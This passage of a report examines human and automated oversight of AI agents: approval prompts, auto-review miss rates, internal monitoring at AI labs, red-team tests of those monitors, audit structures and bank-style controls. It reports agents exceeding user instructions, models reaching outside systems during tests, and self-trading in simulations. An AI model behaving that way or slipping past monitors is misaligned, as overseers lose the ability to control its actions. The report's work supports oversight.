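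Many users bypass at least some approval prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since a user may be tired of being asked.

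*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effects clear.

People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse interactive Claude Code sessions from people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops, and the median turn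 lasts about 45 seconds.

Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving actions to monitoring them, or from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop. That is plausible, but anyone who reached 750 sessions by the study's publication in February had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have been bolder from the start. Their interruptions may also have had little to do with risk. Anthropic's model Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reasons were that the user wanted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) and that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). None of the top five was specifically about a dangerous action.

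### Automatic screening and its error rates

OpenAI released its replacement, Auto-review, in April 2026. Anthropic first offered its version, auto mode, as a research preview, and its *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans.

Both systems let routine actions, such as reading files or editing the project, go ahead. A separate AI model assesses the rest, considering what the user asked for and whether the action could cause serious or irreversible harm. If it refuses an action, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user, and repeated refusals end the automatic process. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it covers only requests that would otherwise wait for a person.

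Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Codex carries out 9,280 within the sandbox. The other 720 would previously have interrupted the user. The reviewer approves 713 of these and refuses seven. The agent finds another way in four of the refused cases, and the user has to deal with the other three.

The companies have published these error rates:

| Test cases | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions missed |
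|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: 10,000 real actions inside Anthropic | 0.4% | |
| Claude Code: 52 real actions that went beyond the user's instructions | | 17% |
| Claude Code: 1,000 artificial data leaks | | 5.7% |
| Claude Code: attacks devised by Apollo Research, an outside firm | | 12%, then 7% after improvements |
| Codex: real requests to leave the sandbox, inside OpenAI | 0.9% | |
| Codex: artificial cases of going beyond instructions | | 9.7% |

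The 17% figure is probably the most informative, because it comes from real cases in which an agent was trying to help and went too far. That is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also drew these cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they can't include harm that nobody noticed.

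OpenAI's 0.9% has a different weakness, because the company compared the reviewer's decisions with requests that users had approved. Users approve nearly everything, so some of the reviewer's refusals may have been right.

The rates also reflect a choice about which errors matter more. Anthropic found that a strict first check alone would block 8.5% of harmless actions and miss 6.6% of the 52 harmful ones. Adding a slower second check of the actions it flagged reduced wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

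A programmer might well prefer that balance, but a bank's payments team might not. Wrongly blocking an action at least causes little disruption here, because the agent usually tries something else, whereas a false alarm from an ordinary monitor takes up a reviewer's time.

### People and the screening program on the same commands

A 17% miss rate is much lower than the rate at which people missed dangerous commands in an Anthropic coding study. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

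The testers would also have added little as a second check. They caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers and auto mode had made their mistakes independently, the testers should have caught about 16.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to welcome this result, and the testers had no stake in the code. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for it was weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. In the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong AI advice led medical experts to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. The 560 include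 cases where the advice was right, so the rate after wrong advice must have been higher.

The effort of disagreeing also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI system's help and were less likely to correct its errors when doing so took extra work. Permission prompts have the same imbalance, since approving takes a keystroke while refusing may mean finding another way to do the job.

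Programmers reviewing finished code show a similar pattern. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six programming tasks and an agent to write the code. In two of each person's tasks, the code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

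A visible failure made them more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, so the difference could shrink in a larger experiment.

Outside the laboratory, *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews of agent-written code by 400 people who had each done at least ten. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second, and comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, and the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the change in how people reviewed their code.

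### Remedies that researchers have tested

A better approval prompt helps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) begins with a case where each step looks acceptable. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into report.csv, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look right, so a user who sees only the last request has little reason to refuse.

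The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of prompt and gave each person six acceptable and six forbidden requests.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Acceptable requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
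| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The extra information clearly reduced mistakes, but the further gain from organising it could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the forbidden requests. Half of all the requests they saw were forbidden, and people who expect forbidden requests that often presumably check more carefully than a programmer who sees one a month.

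The better prompt also takes 33 seconds, twice as long as the short one. At that rate, the 720 requests in OpenAI's illustration would take 6.6 hours, while the three that remain after screening would take less than two minutes. Automatic screening therefore makes careful human approval practical for the few requests that still need it.

Another idea is to let users set rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. People asked to approve or reject each action blocked 59.6% of these. People who first wrote rules for four types of action blocked only about 40%.

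The rules did badly because most of them left the decision to the user. Participants could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The "never" rules blocked all 31 of the actions they covered. Some approvals were harmless, since almost everyone was happy for the agent to phone the airport, but a rule is not a hard limit if the user can still approve the action.

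Yan also tested automated review. The model detected all seven unrequested actions but left the final decision to the participants, who approved them 46% of the time. A company that introduces automatic screening needs to know which risky actions the program blocks and which it only refers to a user who wants to finish the task.

Telling people what they missed may help too. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results. Practice could account for some of that improvement.

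Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company sells a product that benefits from this view, but the independent experiments also suggest that approving routine commands one by one gives weak protection. There is still reason to review rare, serious actions, and Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

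### Who acts as the second line

A programmer who uses a coding agent is in the first line. So is the screening program, even though a supplier built it, because the business uses it to get work done. Neither is independent in the way a second line should be. The programmer wants the task finished, and Anthropic advertises that auto mode users at its business customers submit about 25% more code changes. Both suppliers also use their own models as reviewers, so the agent and its reviewer may share weaknesses.

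The administrator's control panel is the closest thing to a second-line power. Administrators can use it to set the default mode for a whole company, switch auto mode off, and prohibit additional actions even if a user asks for them. At Garner Health, administrators used the panel to give auto mode to all 550 employees. But administrators usually work in IT or engineering, which are normally part of the first line. A technology risk team that does not report to engineering could approve the settings and any changes to them, while administrators apply them.

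Leaving the settings alone is also a decision, because the supplier can change the defaults. On 14 August, the supplier changed the product, and a Team customer that had never chosen a default got a new approver for its agents' actions. A second line that had locked the old setting could have tested the new one before switching to it.

That test should use the company's own systems, because the published error rates come mostly from the suppliers' staff and artificial cases. The second line can also repeat Anthropic's experiment by showing employees a dangerous-looking command that does nothing if they approve it. If 200 programmers each see one such prompt, the company could estimate its catch rate to within about five percentage points, provided that rate is as low as the testers'. Running the same commands through the screening program would show whether the company's settings catch what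 its employees miss.

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating code reviewers and checking anyone with a long run of approvals. Checking long runs suits code review better than permission prompts. If decisions are independent, a reviewer who approves 37% of changes has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of approving a given ten in a row, while a user who approves 97% of prompts has about a 22% chance of approving a given 50 in a row. A long run of approved prompts is therefore weak evidence of inattention.

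### Records for an independent reviewer

Reviewing the finished code cannot replace a record of what the agent did. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that an agent's actions may have effects that never appear in the code. An agent could read a password file or upload customer data and still produce a flawless program. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly concludes that later review needs "a record of actions, not of predictions".

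Hossain and colleagues provide some evidence about what that record should contain. They built a monitor that keeps its own account of an agent's actions, then removed parts of it and tested it on 80 scripted violations that built up over several steps.

| Information available to the monitor | Violations caught |
|---|---|
| Complete | 86% |
| Some events missing | 64% |
| No links showing which data went into each file | 60% |
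| No comparison with the user's instructions | 38% |
| No account of the effects of earlier steps | 20% |

An independent reviewer therefore needs the original instruction, every action in order with its exact details, and the origin of any data that left the company. The reviewer should be able to check this record against the systems where the actions took effect.

The reviewer also needs a record of the controls, including the settings and the version of the screening program in use at the time, each refusal, and what the agent did next. Some of this information already exists. Trębacz and colleagues track how often Codex requests approval, how often those requests are refused, and how often users override the decision. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI’s Auto-Review Mode Cuts Interruptions For Low-Risk Codex Actions* reports that OpenAI also keeps detailed logs of the agent's actions.

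The record of each approval should show who or what gave it and how long the decision took. If a log records only "approved", the reviewer can't tell whether a programmer studied the command for half a minute, a rule set three months earlier allowed it, or the screening program allowed it while the programmer was away.

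## Independent oversight inside frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, also use their AI agents internally, sometimes in versions that nobody outside has tried. An agent may write code for training the next model, or run some of the tests meant to show that the model is safe. A fault in the agent can therefore damage the company's controls as well as its product. These companies also have much less practice than banks at keeping a risk function separate from the business.

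### Which teams would fill each line

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, explained how frontier AI companies could adopt the three lines model. He had found no earlier proposal detailed enough to follow. He focused on research labs such as OpenAI and DeepMind, and large technology companies such as Google and Microsoft. None of them seemed to have adopted the model, although the large technology companies all appeared to have internal auditors.

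In Schuett's scheme, the first line consists of the people who build AI systems and their managers. At a lab, responsibility starts with the lead of each research project and rises through the heads of research areas to an executive such as the chief technology officer. He advises against splitting the top job between executives because that can dilute responsibility.

The second line would mainly be the risk management and the legal and compliance teams, with a chief risk officer accountable for the whole process. In 2022, large technology companies already had risk teams, though these mostly worried about lawsuits and reputation, and labs usually had none. Lawyers belong in the second line only if they advise the business and do not make its decisions.

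Schuett thinks companies should arguably avoid giving second-line duties to their technical safety, ethics, policy or governance teams, which rarely consider themselves responsible for managing risk. This advice is hard to follow when overseeing AI agents. The people best able to tell whether a model is behaving strangely probably work in technical safety, and a risk department without them might not understand what it was monitoring.

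Internal audit forms the third line. It can examine the company's policies, commission outside audits, or hire a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Large companies had auditors who knew little about AI, and labs had AI experts but usually no auditors. Schuett advised the large companies to "bring AI to internal audit" and the labs to "bring internal audit to AI".

### The gaps it could close, and the evidence

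Schuett describes several ways a risk can go unmanaged. Nobody may be responsible for it, two teams may each assume the other is dealing with it, or the person in charge may lack the expertise, information or time. For example, a security team might assume that safety researchers watch how internal agents behave, while the researchers assume that security records every session. Agents set up for a one-week experiment could then go unmonitored. An auditor could find this gap by listing every place where agents run and asking for the name of the person who monitors each one.

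Schuett also expects internal audits to help where controls look good on paper but fail in practice, such as a mandatory review that researchers can easily get around. Most directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them, so internal auditors would give the board a second source of information. External auditors can help, but they may lack context, companies may keep sensitive research from them, and they usually assess the company only at a single point in time. Schuett therefore regards them as a complement to internal auditors.

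Schuett acknowledges that the evidence for the three lines model is thin. He found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Some studies support internal audit, but that is only one part of the model. In one, 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany compared units they had audited with units they had not, and managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk. The sample was small, and the study measured only perceived risk. The full model is hard to study because researchers cannot easily assign companies to adopt it at random, and companies implement it in different ways. Even good evidence from banks might not apply to AI developers, which do more research and create broader risks.

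Schuett also repeats an older criticism, that a second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. This matters more for agents than for most of the risks he had in mind. The indicators he suggests for the second line include the number of incidents and the share of staff who have had training. A risk officer could read these every month without learning what an agent did the night before. Schuett specifies who should be responsible, but not how quickly they need to know.

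### The EU's version

Schuett had suggested that European standards for AI should include the three lines. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, comes close to doing so. The chapter is for providers of the most advanced models, and its chairs assumed that only about five to 15 companies would be subject to the obligations it covers.

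The code divides responsibility for the most serious risks, such as large cyberattacks, into four parts. *Ownership* goes to the executives who run research and product development. *Support and monitoring* goes to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who "must not also be responsible" for research or products. *Assurance* goes to someone such as a head of internal audit, with outside help as appropriate. *Oversight* goes to a committee of the board or another independent body.

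The condition on the monitoring executive is stricter than the European rule for trading algorithms, which only bars monitors from reporting to the trader. A natural candidate, such as a head of safety, would fail it if they also led the research that trains new models, however committed to safety they were. But the condition applies only to the executive, so the engineers who build the monitor could still depend on the research department for data, permissions and promotion.

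The code also expects companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Risk departments don't usually budget for computing power, but an AI monitor that reads every agent's work runs on the same chips the researchers use. If a company spends $200 million a year running internal agents and monitoring adds 5% to that, the second line needs $10 million of computing power that the head of research cannot take back before a launch.

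The code's division of responsibilities does not give the monitoring executive the power to halt a training run or a release. Companies do not have to adopt this division, which is only one way to meet the code's requirement for clear responsibilities, and following the code is itself optional. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that providers may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission has been able to enforce providers' obligations under the Act only since 2 August 2026, so there is little experience of how strictly it will assess independence.

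### The White House accord and the Illinois audit law

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control. They correspond roughly to the earlier schemes:

| Role | Schuett's proposal | EU code | White House accord |
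|---|---|---|---|
| Run the controls | Research and product managers | Executives in charge of research and products | Internal controls during training and deployment |
| Monitor and challenge | Risk, legal and compliance teams | An executive who does not run research or products | An internal team that checks the controls and the repair of problems |
| Give assurance | Internal audit | Internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate | An independent outside auditor or evaluator |
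| Oversee | Board of directors | Board committee or another independent body | Independent board committee |

The accord relies more on outsiders than Schuett did. It includes internal auditors only among those who report to the board committee, but gives an outside auditor a separate layer. A lab with no internal audit department can hire a firm much faster than it can build a department. However, an outside auditor visits only from time to time, while internal AI agents work every day.

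*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies agreed that each would form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

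The auditors will therefore arrive up to a month before the standards. They could use that time to point out weak standards while these are still easy to change, but they would then be auditing rules they had helped to write. The companies have set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract on 31 December and hear nothing from its auditor until the following autumn.

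The two accounts also describe different tasks for the internal team. In September, its task was to check that controls and monitoring worked, but in the December commitment it is to monitor model safety. If one team both runs the monitor and checks it, the company has merged the first two layers, and nobody inside looks for what the monitor missed. Neither account mentions a condition like the EU's that would keep the head of research from running the team.

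All of this is voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formal self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". The text leaves room for later laws. The accord's main practical value may be that it lists specific actions with dates, so outsiders can at least ask in February which companies have taken them.

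Illinois has gone further with a law, signed in July 2026, that requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any US state, according to Morrison Foerster. A yearly audit suits questions whose answers change slowly, such as whether the monitoring team has enough staff or whether anyone has overruled it. It is too infrequent to be the main check on a monitor whose coverage may change whenever researchers start a new kind of experiment.

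The companies will choose and pay their own auditors under the accord, as companies do for financial audits. The EU code defines an independent outsider as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. A fee does not necessarily make an auditor dependent, but an auditor that earns half its income from one AI developer would find it hard to deliver a damaging report. Publishing the share of an auditor's revenue that comes from each client would make its independence easier to judge.

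### Who monitors the agents at three companies

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) described in March how OpenAI's system reviews the sessions of internal coding agents after they end. An AI model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads each agent's actions and internal reasoning, looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or company rules, and sends suspicious cases to people.

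This arrangement would pass part of Siva's test of independent oversight, because the agent does not decide when a person looks. It does less well on the part about information, because the monitor relies partly on the agent's account of its reasoning and both systems come from OpenAI.

Technical staff probably run the system, rather than a risk department. Two outside researchers who tested it in the summer interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers, including people from the monitoring and safety-systems teams. Schuett would have kept such teams out of the second line.

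*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that the outside test found gaps in the monitoring as it stood on 21 July. One employee from each of two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, carried out the test. OpenAI said in October that it now monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own attempts at a task.

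A second line could verify this large commitment with the kind of daily reconciliation that JPMorgan lacked, using records from the software that assigns work to OpenAI's chips. It would also need to check how the company decides that a model is less capable than GPT-6 Astra, since that judgement determines which runs are exempt from monitoring.

Anthropic's monitoring has had a similar outside check. METR (2026) reported in March that one of its staff, David Rein, had spent three weeks testing some of the company's internal monitoring and security systems. He found several weaknesses, some of which Anthropic had since repaired. None of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in the company's published report on the risk of sabotage by its model Opus 4.6.

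Rein also contributed to the test at OpenAI, which suggests that few people do this work. Six companies are due to hire auditors within weeks of one another. Some will probably hire accounting or security firms whose staff know how to audit controls but have never tried to evade an AI monitor.

Both tests lasted three weeks and gave the testers far better access than an outsider normally gets. The test at OpenAI produced a 61-page internal report, which went to the company's researchers and security staff. They can fix the problems, but the report assessed their own work, so under the accord's fourth layer a board committee should also receive such reports.

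Google DeepMind took part in METR's wider research on whether AI systems could start operating without permission inside AI companies, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. Unlike the other two, DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which already had an internal audit function in 2022. Schuett would add AI specialists to that function instead of creating a new one. DeepMind could therefore have a third line sooner than a lab that starts from nothing. But Alphabet's directors also oversee search, advertising and cloud computing, and a concern about one research agent may have to pass through several layers of management to reach them.

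It is unclear at all three companies who the monitoring staff report to and whether they can stop a training run on their own authority. Outside tests of the software do not answer either question. They can show whether a monitor would flag a dangerous session, but the company's reporting lines determine whether the engineer who reads the alert can halt the session outside working hours without hurting their chances of promotion.

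### The power to stop a model

In at least one case, a company paused access to a model after it failed in ways that tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a limited number of staff were using the model, which was trained to work on long tasks, and that the company used the failures to design new tests.

Validation sometimes fails, as it did here, but because the release was limited, few people were using the model when the problems appeared. A second line could require a limited release for every new model, cap the number of users and the systems the model can reach, and approve each increase. It would then make a few decisions a month, a pace people can manage.

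The example doesn't show how the company would handle a pause that its research leaders opposed. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, some employees had already done the job of a second line but lacked the standing to get executives to act. British parliamentarians made the same complaint about bank compliance officers in 2013, and creating a new safety team would not by itself give its members that standing.

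In one respect, stopping is easier for an AI company than for a broker. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they can pause a run and resume it later. If a run uses 20,000 chips at $2.50 an hour each, a six-hour pause wastes about $300,000. If a real fault would do $30 million of damage in that time, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of one is above 1%. An agent that helps researchers with their code can usually wait six hours too.

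A second line could reasonably have the power to pause training and internal use without anyone's consent, but share the decision on public products with the business, because pausing a product that millions of customers use interrupts their work and may itself cause harm. The manager whose deadline is threatened by a pause should not be the one who restarts the run.

### How long it takes to notice

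A stop control is useful only after someone has noticed a problem. The 2026 incidents in which AI models reached outside systems during tests could help show how long that takes. Anthropic reported four such cases involving its Claude models, as Mascellino notes, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own. Anthropic says it disclosed its four cases between 30 July and 9 September.

Those dates show only the latest the company could have noticed. An incident has at least three relevant dates: when it happened, when someone noticed it, and when the company told others. The 41 days between Anthropic's first disclosure and its last could mean that the later cases happened later, which would suggest to a second line that the fault continued after the first warning. They could also mean that the company took longer to find the later cases, which would suggest slow monitoring, or longer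 to report them, which would suggest slow escalation.

Who notices a mistake also matters. Anthropic disclosed the four cases itself, while UK government testers reported a separate one. If a company usually learns of its agents' mistakes from outsiders, its monitoring is not working, even if it responds quickly to their reports. Anthropic also found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, and actions that a model hid would probably take longer to find.

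European reporting deadlines do little to encourage fast detection. Under the code, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware that its model was involved. If a model breaks into another company's system on 1 March and its developer notices on 30 April, a report on 5 May is on time, 65 days after the event. The deadlines for other harms, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious damage to property, also start when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement.

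The regulator could still use the reports to identify slow detection. Each report must include the date the incident began, and a company that meets its deadline must have noticed the incident within the five days before reporting it. In the example, the regulator could work out that the company took between 60 and 65 days to notice. It could publish that range for each company without revealing anything about how the incident happened.

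Part of the delay comes from how a company designs its monitor. A monitor that reviews a session only after it ends, like the one OpenAI described in March, cannot raise an alert during the session. If a harmful action is equally likely at any moment, the average delay before the review starts is half the session's length. That is ten minutes for a 20-minute coding task and two and a half days for an agent that works on a problem for five days, and the model can act on its mistake throughout. As agents take on longer tasks, the same monitor that was fast enough last year becomes too slow. The remedy is to review long sessions in segments, perhaps every few minutes.

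Closed tests are easier to oversee. If a test environment should have no internet access, a separate program on the company's network can check for outside connections. Any connection means something is wrong, even if the cause is a harmless configuration error, so false alarms are not a problem. The second line can therefore insist that an alert stop the test automatically.

A company can also measure its detection time without waiting for an incident. Each quarter, the second line could start 20 harmless sessions that break an internal rule, at random hours and in different departments, and record how long a person takes to respond. The board committee should see the slowest responses and the misses as well as the average. If staff find 18 sessions within 40 minutes and miss the other two, the average for the 18 will look excellent, even though the monitor probably does not cover the part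 of the company where the other two ran.

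## Which financial controls carry over to AI agents

Banks and AI companies are trying to control agents with limits, monitors and independent reviews that finance developed for trading software and statistical models. Former bank supervisors disagree about how well these controls fit agents.

### The case for extending what banks already have

Patrick Harker, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia from 2015 to 2025, writes in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have some tools to keep banks' AI systems safe.

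*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), from IBM Promontory, which advises banks on regulation, describes AI as a new way for familiar risks to arise. It keeps the three lines of defense but changes how the second line works. It still treats testing before launch as essential, but risk staff would also continuously track policy violations, unusual tool use and each agent's permissions.

The Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* accepts that banks may find it harder to test every scenario before launch, but suggests that they could compensate with continuous monitoring, ongoing audit and real-time circuit breakers. This is a good argument, because a control can work even if nobody anticipated the cause of the accident. Nobody at Knight Capital foresaw the fault in its router, but an enforced position limit would have contained the loss.

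Sultan Meghji warns in a 2026 newsletter that banks which treat AI as a new category can spend eighteen months on committees, policies and consultants. He would instead put high-risk uses through the existing model programme and document each gap and the control that compensates for it. Antonella Serine similarly argues in *Is the Three Lines Model Still Valid in the Agentic Era?* (2026) that the three lines still work if the second line turns its principles into specific thresholds, triggers for intervention and requirements for evidence.

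### The case that agents break the old categories

Michael Hsu, who led the OCC from May 2021 to February 2025, considers it a "category error" to force AI into an existing framework because it seems close enough. His essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) compares this with how banks and regulators treated everything rated AAA as low risk before 2008, whether it was a company's bond or a complicated bundle of mortgages.

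Hsu gave a more recent example in a podcast interview, transcribed in StationLM's *Banks Can't Wait on AI, Former OCC Chief Hsu Says* (2026). Within about a week, three banks told him how they were managing basically the same AI product. One treated it as a model, another as software, and the third as a service from an outside supplier. Each bank's team would probably look hardest for the risks it already knew.

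He says validation works as a gate for models that are "single purpose calculators", whereas people can ask an agent to do almost anything. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026), a survey of research, adds that an agentic system may make hundreds or thousands of small decisions a second, which together determine a firm's strategy and risk. Some agents can also keep changing their own strategies in response to the market, according to the survey. This is a stronger argument for a new framework than speed alone, which is a weak one because Knight's router averaged about 1,500 trades a second in 2012.

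Hsu also questions the three lines, asking who would be the first line and who the second if a bank adopted an AI coding platform to rewrite its old software. He still wants at least as much control, and would like banks to write detailed practices for AI before an accident. An industry group wrote such practices after the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998, and regulators effectively adopted them. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* similarly supports removing agents from guidance that did not fit them, but describes putting nothing in its place as a risk.

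In practice, the two sides recommend many of the same things. IBM Promontory says banks must "substantially" adapt each part of model risk management, so it does not treat the old framework as sufficient. Hsu's list of good practices includes running a second model in parallel, much like the benchmarking in SR 11-7. It is more useful to ask what conditions each financial control depends on and whether a particular agent meets them.

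| Assumption | Controls that depend on it |
|---|---|
| Harm adds up in one unit | Hard limits on losses or exposure |
| People know the possible actions in advance | Hard limits, pattern tests |
| Stopping is safe | Stop controls |
| The validated version is the one running | Validation |
| The monitor does not share the system's errors | Monitoring, benchmarking |
| The system behaves the same when watched | Validation, tests of monitors |

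### Adding up the harm

A bank measures trading losses in money, so it can add up the positions of 50 desks and compare the total with its capital. The total can be wrong, as JPMorgan's VaR figure was in 2012, and it does not capture market abuse. For most accidents, however, the second line can use it to estimate how much the bank could lose.

Some agents also do harm that a bank can measure in money. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends explicit risk budgets for trading agents, and a company can just as easily set one for refunds. But IBM Promontory concedes that AI in general has "no single, discrete exposure to measure or constrain". For example, a customer service agent could disclose one customer's address and give misleading mortgage advice to another, and the bank would have no obvious way to add the two harms together.

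The second line can instead cap a quantity that usually increases with the harm, such as the number of customer records an agent opens. If the service agent normally opens 60 an hour, a cap of 200 leaves room for a busy day and limits a leak to 200 customers an hour. This method fails when a single action, such as deleting a database, can do enormous damage. A bank has to block such commands or require a person's approval, whatever the agent's total for the day.

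Risk scores can help a bank decide which agents to test most thoroughly, but they are a poor substitute for a risk budget. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) rates an agent's possible impact from 1 to 10 and its autonomy from 1 to 5, and also takes its tools into account. Two agents with an impact of 5 do not together equal one with an impact of 10, so the second line can't allocate points the way it allocates trading limits.

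### Knowing the possible actions

A stock order specifies a stock, whether to buy or sell it, a quantity and usually a price. Knight did not know how its router might fail, but it could have known that any failure would reach the market as orders. One check on outgoing orders could therefore cover many unforeseen faults.

Agents are often less predictable than conventional algorithms. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that when an analyst cannot list the dangerous scenarios in advance, this is "the generic situation for agentic AI". *The Agentic ETF* (2026), a proposal for investment funds run by agents, concedes that an agent's failures are harder to list beforehand than a conventional algorithm's. Agents can also cause problems without malfunctioning. *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* (Galletti, 2026)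 points out that an unexpected action in pursuit of an assigned goal may be hard to spot in real time, and that the problem can compound if the agent keeps working.

Unforeseen scenarios are less of a problem when the possible actions are known. A bank cannot list every reason an agent might pay the wrong person, but it can put every payment through the same check. *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) describes such a check. The agent proposes an action in a fixed format, and a separate program that contains no AI checks details such as the amount, recipient, approval and current policy. If the action passes, the program issues a single-use token tied to those details. The payment system then checks the token and rejects the payment if the recipient has changed.

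Gong and colleagues tested a prototype on 36 artificial attacks, including changed recipients, expired permissions and reused tokens. All 36 succeeded with no independent check, 20 succeeded when the software running the agent did the checking, and none got past the separate gate. All three arrangements accepted the eight legitimate requests. The experiment used no live language model, and Gong and colleagues say that perfect scores are expected when a check is mandatory. The results therefore show that the gate enforces its rules, but not how many harmful payments would comply with those rules.

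*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,680 simulated trading sessions with two Claude models, in which every conduct alert involved an agent trading with itself. Gates that rejected such orders removed all the alerts, but in one arrangement they also reduced one model's completed two-sided trades by about 15%. The paper warns that zero alerts do not establish compliance. Here they show only that the gates stopped self-trading, the one kind of misconduct the alerts had picked up.

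A gate also works only if the agent can't bypass it. Gong and colleagues hold that independent functions must test whether the gate's records are complete, which calls for the kind of daily reconciliation that JPMorgan's trade surveillance lacked. An agent with a command line is much harder to confine, because it can write a program to do something that nobody put on the list of actions.

### Stopping safely

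When a broker cancels its unexecuted orders, its position stops growing. But if the software was hedging a client's trade, the broker is left with the part not yet hedged.

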